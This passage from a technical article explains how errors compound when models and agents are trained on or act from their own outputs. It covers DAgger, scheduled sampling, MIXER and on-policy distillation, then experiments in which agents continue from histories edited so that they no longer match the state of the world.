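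If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and doesn't depend on T, so the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T, as it is for plain imitation.

The proof that DAgger reaches a low ε also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a type of loss function that neural networks generally don't have. It assumes, too, that some policy available to the learner can match the expert in the situations collected. A policy too simple to copy the expert's recoveries would keep a high error rate however many examples it had.

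Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. More laps of expert driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so mistakes were easy to undo.

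Each round needed about 1,000 answers from a person, so fifteen rounds needed about 15,000. At the controller's rate of five decisions a second, that is about 50 minutes of steering. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the method used 5,000 answers a round for 20 rounds, or 100,000 in total, but a planning program with access to the game's internal state supplied them, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Collecting 100,000 answers from specialists in a hospital would be much harder.

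The learner also has to make mistakes to reach the situations they lead to, which is harmless in a game but not on a public road. Developers can let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds. In the Mario experiment, where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long, the learner travelled an average distance of 3,030 when the expert's share was halved each round, compared with 2,980 when the learner acted alone after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the learner acting alone was stuck in the same places for much of the early rounds.

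### Scheduled sampling and the wrong target

DAgger doesn't always need new labels from an expert. Ross and colleagues also used it to read handwritten words one letter at a time, with each guess helping to predict the next letter. The right letter at each position doesn't depend on the model's earlier guesses, so the existing labels were enough. Accuracy was 83.6% when the model trained with the true previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger.

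Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, applies a similar idea to generated sentences. Before predicting each word, the model receives the true previous word with probability r and otherwise a word it generated itself. Training starts with r = 1, which is teacher forcing, and gradually lowers it. The target is always the next word of the original sentence.

Scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces true words with the model's own during training, raised the BLEU score on image captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so some of the gain may have come from training on imperfect input. Training only on the model's own words from the start gave 11.2.

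Unlike the next letter in a handwriting sample, the right next word in a sentence depends on the words already written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the training sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". Scheduled sampling then trains the model to write "walk" again, because that is the fifth word of the training sentence. An expert asked to continue the model's sentence would probably have ended it.

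Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the problem remains even with unlimited data. He considered sequences of two words. When the model sees the true first word z, the best prediction for the second is P(x₂|z). When the model's own word replaces the first one, the target comes from a sentence whose first word the model never saw, so the best it can do is to predict the overall frequencies P(x₂). If the model has the frequencies of first words right, the prediction that minimises the combined loss is

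r · P(x₂|z) + (1 − r) · P(x₂)

Suppose that half of all sentences are "thank you" and half are "good morning", so "you" should always follow "thank". Scheduled sampling keeps the real first word with probability r and otherwise replaces it with one sampled from the model, but it leaves the target second word unchanged. With r = 0.5, the best prediction after "thank" is therefore "you" with probability 75% and "morning" with probability 25%. A perfect model of these sentences would have an infinite loss, because it gives "morning" zero probability after "thank", and that pair sometimes appears in training. With r = 0, the ideal model ignores the first word.

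Huszár accepted that scheduled sampling had helped to win a captioning contest, and guessed that training had stopped before the model got close to this flawed optimum. The image may also have helped, since it provides a good deal of information about the next word regardless of the words before it. Huszár's analysis would predict the low score with r = 0, although Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning from a model's poor early guesses.

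### Rewarding the whole sequence

Ranzato and colleagues avoided the mismatched targets by scoring complete sentences. In their method, MIXER, the model writes a sentence, which receives a reward r, such as its BLEU score. The training loss is the negative of the expected reward. Training makes every word the model chose more likely if r is above the predicted reward and less likely if r is below it. This requires no target word after each mistake, because the reward depends only on the finished sentence.

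A model that starts by choosing at random among about 10,000 words almost never writes anything worth rewarding. MIXER therefore starts with teacher forcing, then uses the reward for only the last two or three words of each sentence, and gradually extends the reward back to the first word.

The same paper compared four training methods. One fed the model a weighted blend of its own most likely words but kept the original sentence as the target.

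| Training | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 13.0 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Blend of the model's own words | 12.8 | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Scheduled sampling | 12.2 | 20.1 | 28.2 |
| MIXER | 16.2 | 20.7 | 29.2 |

Training a model on its own predictions was clearly not enough to improve it. Feeding the model a blend of its predictions brought no real gain on any task, and scheduled sampling made headline generation worse. MIXER did best on all three tasks, but it was also the only method trained on the metric used to evaluate it, and its gain on headline generation did not carry over to a different metric.

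A single reward also carries little information about a long answer. If a model writes 1,000 words of mathematics and gets the wrong result, the reward lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the faulty one. Distinguishing the correct steps from the faulty one takes many attempts.

### On-policy distillation

A stronger model can give feedback on every word. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes an answer and a larger teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token, given everything the student had written up to that point. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an AI company, uses the penalty

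log p_student(token | prefix) − log p_teacher(token | prefix)

If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is log 60, or about 4.1. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. The teacher takes the place of DAgger's expert and can score a whole answer in one pass.

The average of this penalty over the student's own text is the KL divergence D(Q‖P), where Q is the student's distribution and P is the teacher's. Teacher forcing minimises D(P‖Q), which was only about 0.1 for the model in the earlier example that wrote gibberish one time in ten. For the same model, D(Q‖P) is about 1.1 if the gibberish has a probability of one in a million under P. Huszár argued in 2015 that D(Q‖P) was the better goal for a model meant to write natural text, but it was impractical because nobody can compute the probability that a person would write a given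 sentence. The goal is practical for distillation because a teacher model can compute its own probabilities.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison with off-policy training, in which the student learns from text it didn't write. The students had 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. Averaged over the students, on-policy training improved summaries 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did, translation 1.7 times as much and arithmetic 1.9 times as much.

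The experiments also varied the share of training text that the student wrote. On arithmetic, accuracy typically rose with that share once it passed 25%, and training only on the student's own solutions worked best. Because the teacher and student stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that the source of the text matters. But the fixed training set had only about 5,300 worked solutions, while the student could write new ones throughout training, so some of the benefit may have come from greater variety.

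Later results with larger models mostly concern how much computation training takes. Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more off-policy examples would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the examples already existed. It didn't run that comparison, but extrapolated the trend from 400,000 prompts to about 2 million.

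The developers of Qwen3 reported a comparison with reinforcement learning, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces:

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, so the difference between the last two rows can't come from reducing exposure bias. It probably comes from the more detailed feedback and the knowledge distilled from the teacher. None of these scores measures whether errors still accumulate within an answer. A measure like the excess error that Arora and colleagues computed for GPT-2, taken before and after training, would test this better.

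In one of the lab's examples, the student was asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which answers the question correctly on its own, gave high penalties to the words that led to this approach but none to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. The student therefore learns to avoid the first mistake. It learns to recover from a mistake only where the teacher would have recovered after reading the same text, so a teacher that builds on mistakes in its context can't teach it to recover.

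The teacher can also score only what the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model with no knowledge of a company's internal documents may have no chance of writing the relevant words at first, so it needs ordinary training on the documents beforehand. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has abilities that are new to the student. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of another paper, describes the token-by-token signal as brittle on long tasks, where compounding errors matter most.

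### Practice in the wrong environment

Imitation learning trains a system on the situations an expert reaches. On-policy training instead uses the situations the system itself reaches, which removes the mismatch behind exposure bias. If the environment then changes, the system faces the situations it reaches in the new environment. More practice in the old environment provides no examples of situations that occur only in the new one, and it reinforces the old answer wherever the right answer has changed.

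In the racing experiment, the kart trained and raced on the same track. After 15 rounds of training it never fell off, which is good evidence that the learner had stopped compounding its errors on that track, but not that it could drive on ice. DAgger could teach it to drive on ice if it practised there and the expert again supplied the correct actions, but someone would first have to know that the track had changed.

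The German-to-English translation experiment by Wang and Sennrich, described earlier, varied both the training method and the kind of text. Training the system on its own translations narrowed the gap between its scores on medical and unfamiliar text only from 47.7 to 46.8 BLEU points, although some of that gap may be due to the unfamiliar texts being harder to translate. The same training removed about a fifth of the hallucinations, so it can limit the damage from a distribution shift even though the shift remains.

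The agent experiments also suggest that the choice of training environments matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the results of its own actions, yet most of the gain that Xi and colleagues measured was limited to the training environment. Singh and colleagues trained two versions of a model, each on its own attempts, and the version that had practised on tasks with broken assumptions did much better on new tasks of that kind.

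Agarwal and colleagues found a similar limit in distillation, although they tested new tasks rather than a changed environment. On two sets of tasks absent from the distillation data, on-policy training raised the student's accuracy by 2 points and 1 point. The teacher had started about 10 and 17 points ahead, respectively.

### Cleaning the history

Developers can also try to stop errors from compounding while a system is running by changing its context. Shorter histories and reminders of the true state both helped in the running-total and ledger experiments described earlier. The errors in those tasks existed only in the text, but an agent may also have changed a database or sent an email by mistake, and deleting the mistake from its context doesn't undo those actions.

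Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the exact state of the environment, edited the agent's history, and let another model continue from the same point. In the first set of tasks, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot and entering it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from 319 saved states in which the agent had entered a wrong value. The wrong value always stayed in the grid, and only the history differed.

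| History given to the model | Share of the next slots it got right |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note identifying the error and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| Edited so that the agent seems to have entered the right value | 43.7% |

The share covers the next two or three slots that still needed a correct value, usually including the one with the error. The edited history contained the right value, so a model that copied values from its context should have done better with it than with the original. The actual model did worse, perhaps because it is less likely to return to a slot that appears finished. This can't be the whole explanation, since about two thirds of the loss came from other slots. Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

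The helpful note isn't fully comparable to the edited history because it came from the user, while the edit changed the agent's own action, and a model may weight the two differently. The note also contained a verified answer, which a deployed system often won't have. In a further experiment, a note with only the right value kept most of the benefit, while a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. About three quarters of the original note's benefit came from the slot it named, so it mostly fixed one error.

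In a second experiment, agents worked in AppWorld's simulated everyday apps. The researchers stopped each agent just after it had changed a database, for example by adding a record. They independently varied whether the history reported success or failure and whether the change was really in the database. The table shows how often the same two models then completed the whole task.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
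|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did better when the message was true, even if it reported a failure. They left work undone after a false report of success, and could repeat finished work after a false report of failure, which would charge a customer twice if the work were a payment. In tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

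The AppWorld test was repeated with six more models, making eight in total. The value of a success message depended on the true state of the database in seven of the eight by the usual statistical standard, and in six by a stricter one. The wording of the messages may explain part of this result, because the failure message also stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a confirmation.

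These experiments measure the harm done when a history doesn't match the world, but they don't measure how often that happens. The researchers created the mismatches on purpose, and they didn't test the software that real systems use to summarise long histories. Such software could easily produce a similar mismatch, though, if it summarised a failed attempt to enter a value as "entered the value for Tuesday".

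Deleting the failed step isn't clearly better than rewriting it. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study of small models in which an agent repeated the failed action most often when it retried from a clean context, without completing more tasks. With no record of the failure, nothing in its context favored a different action. Some systems keep the history and the environment consistent by rolling both back to a point before the error. This works for files and test databases, but an email that someone has already read can't be undone, so the agent needs an accurate record of what it sent, including the mistake.
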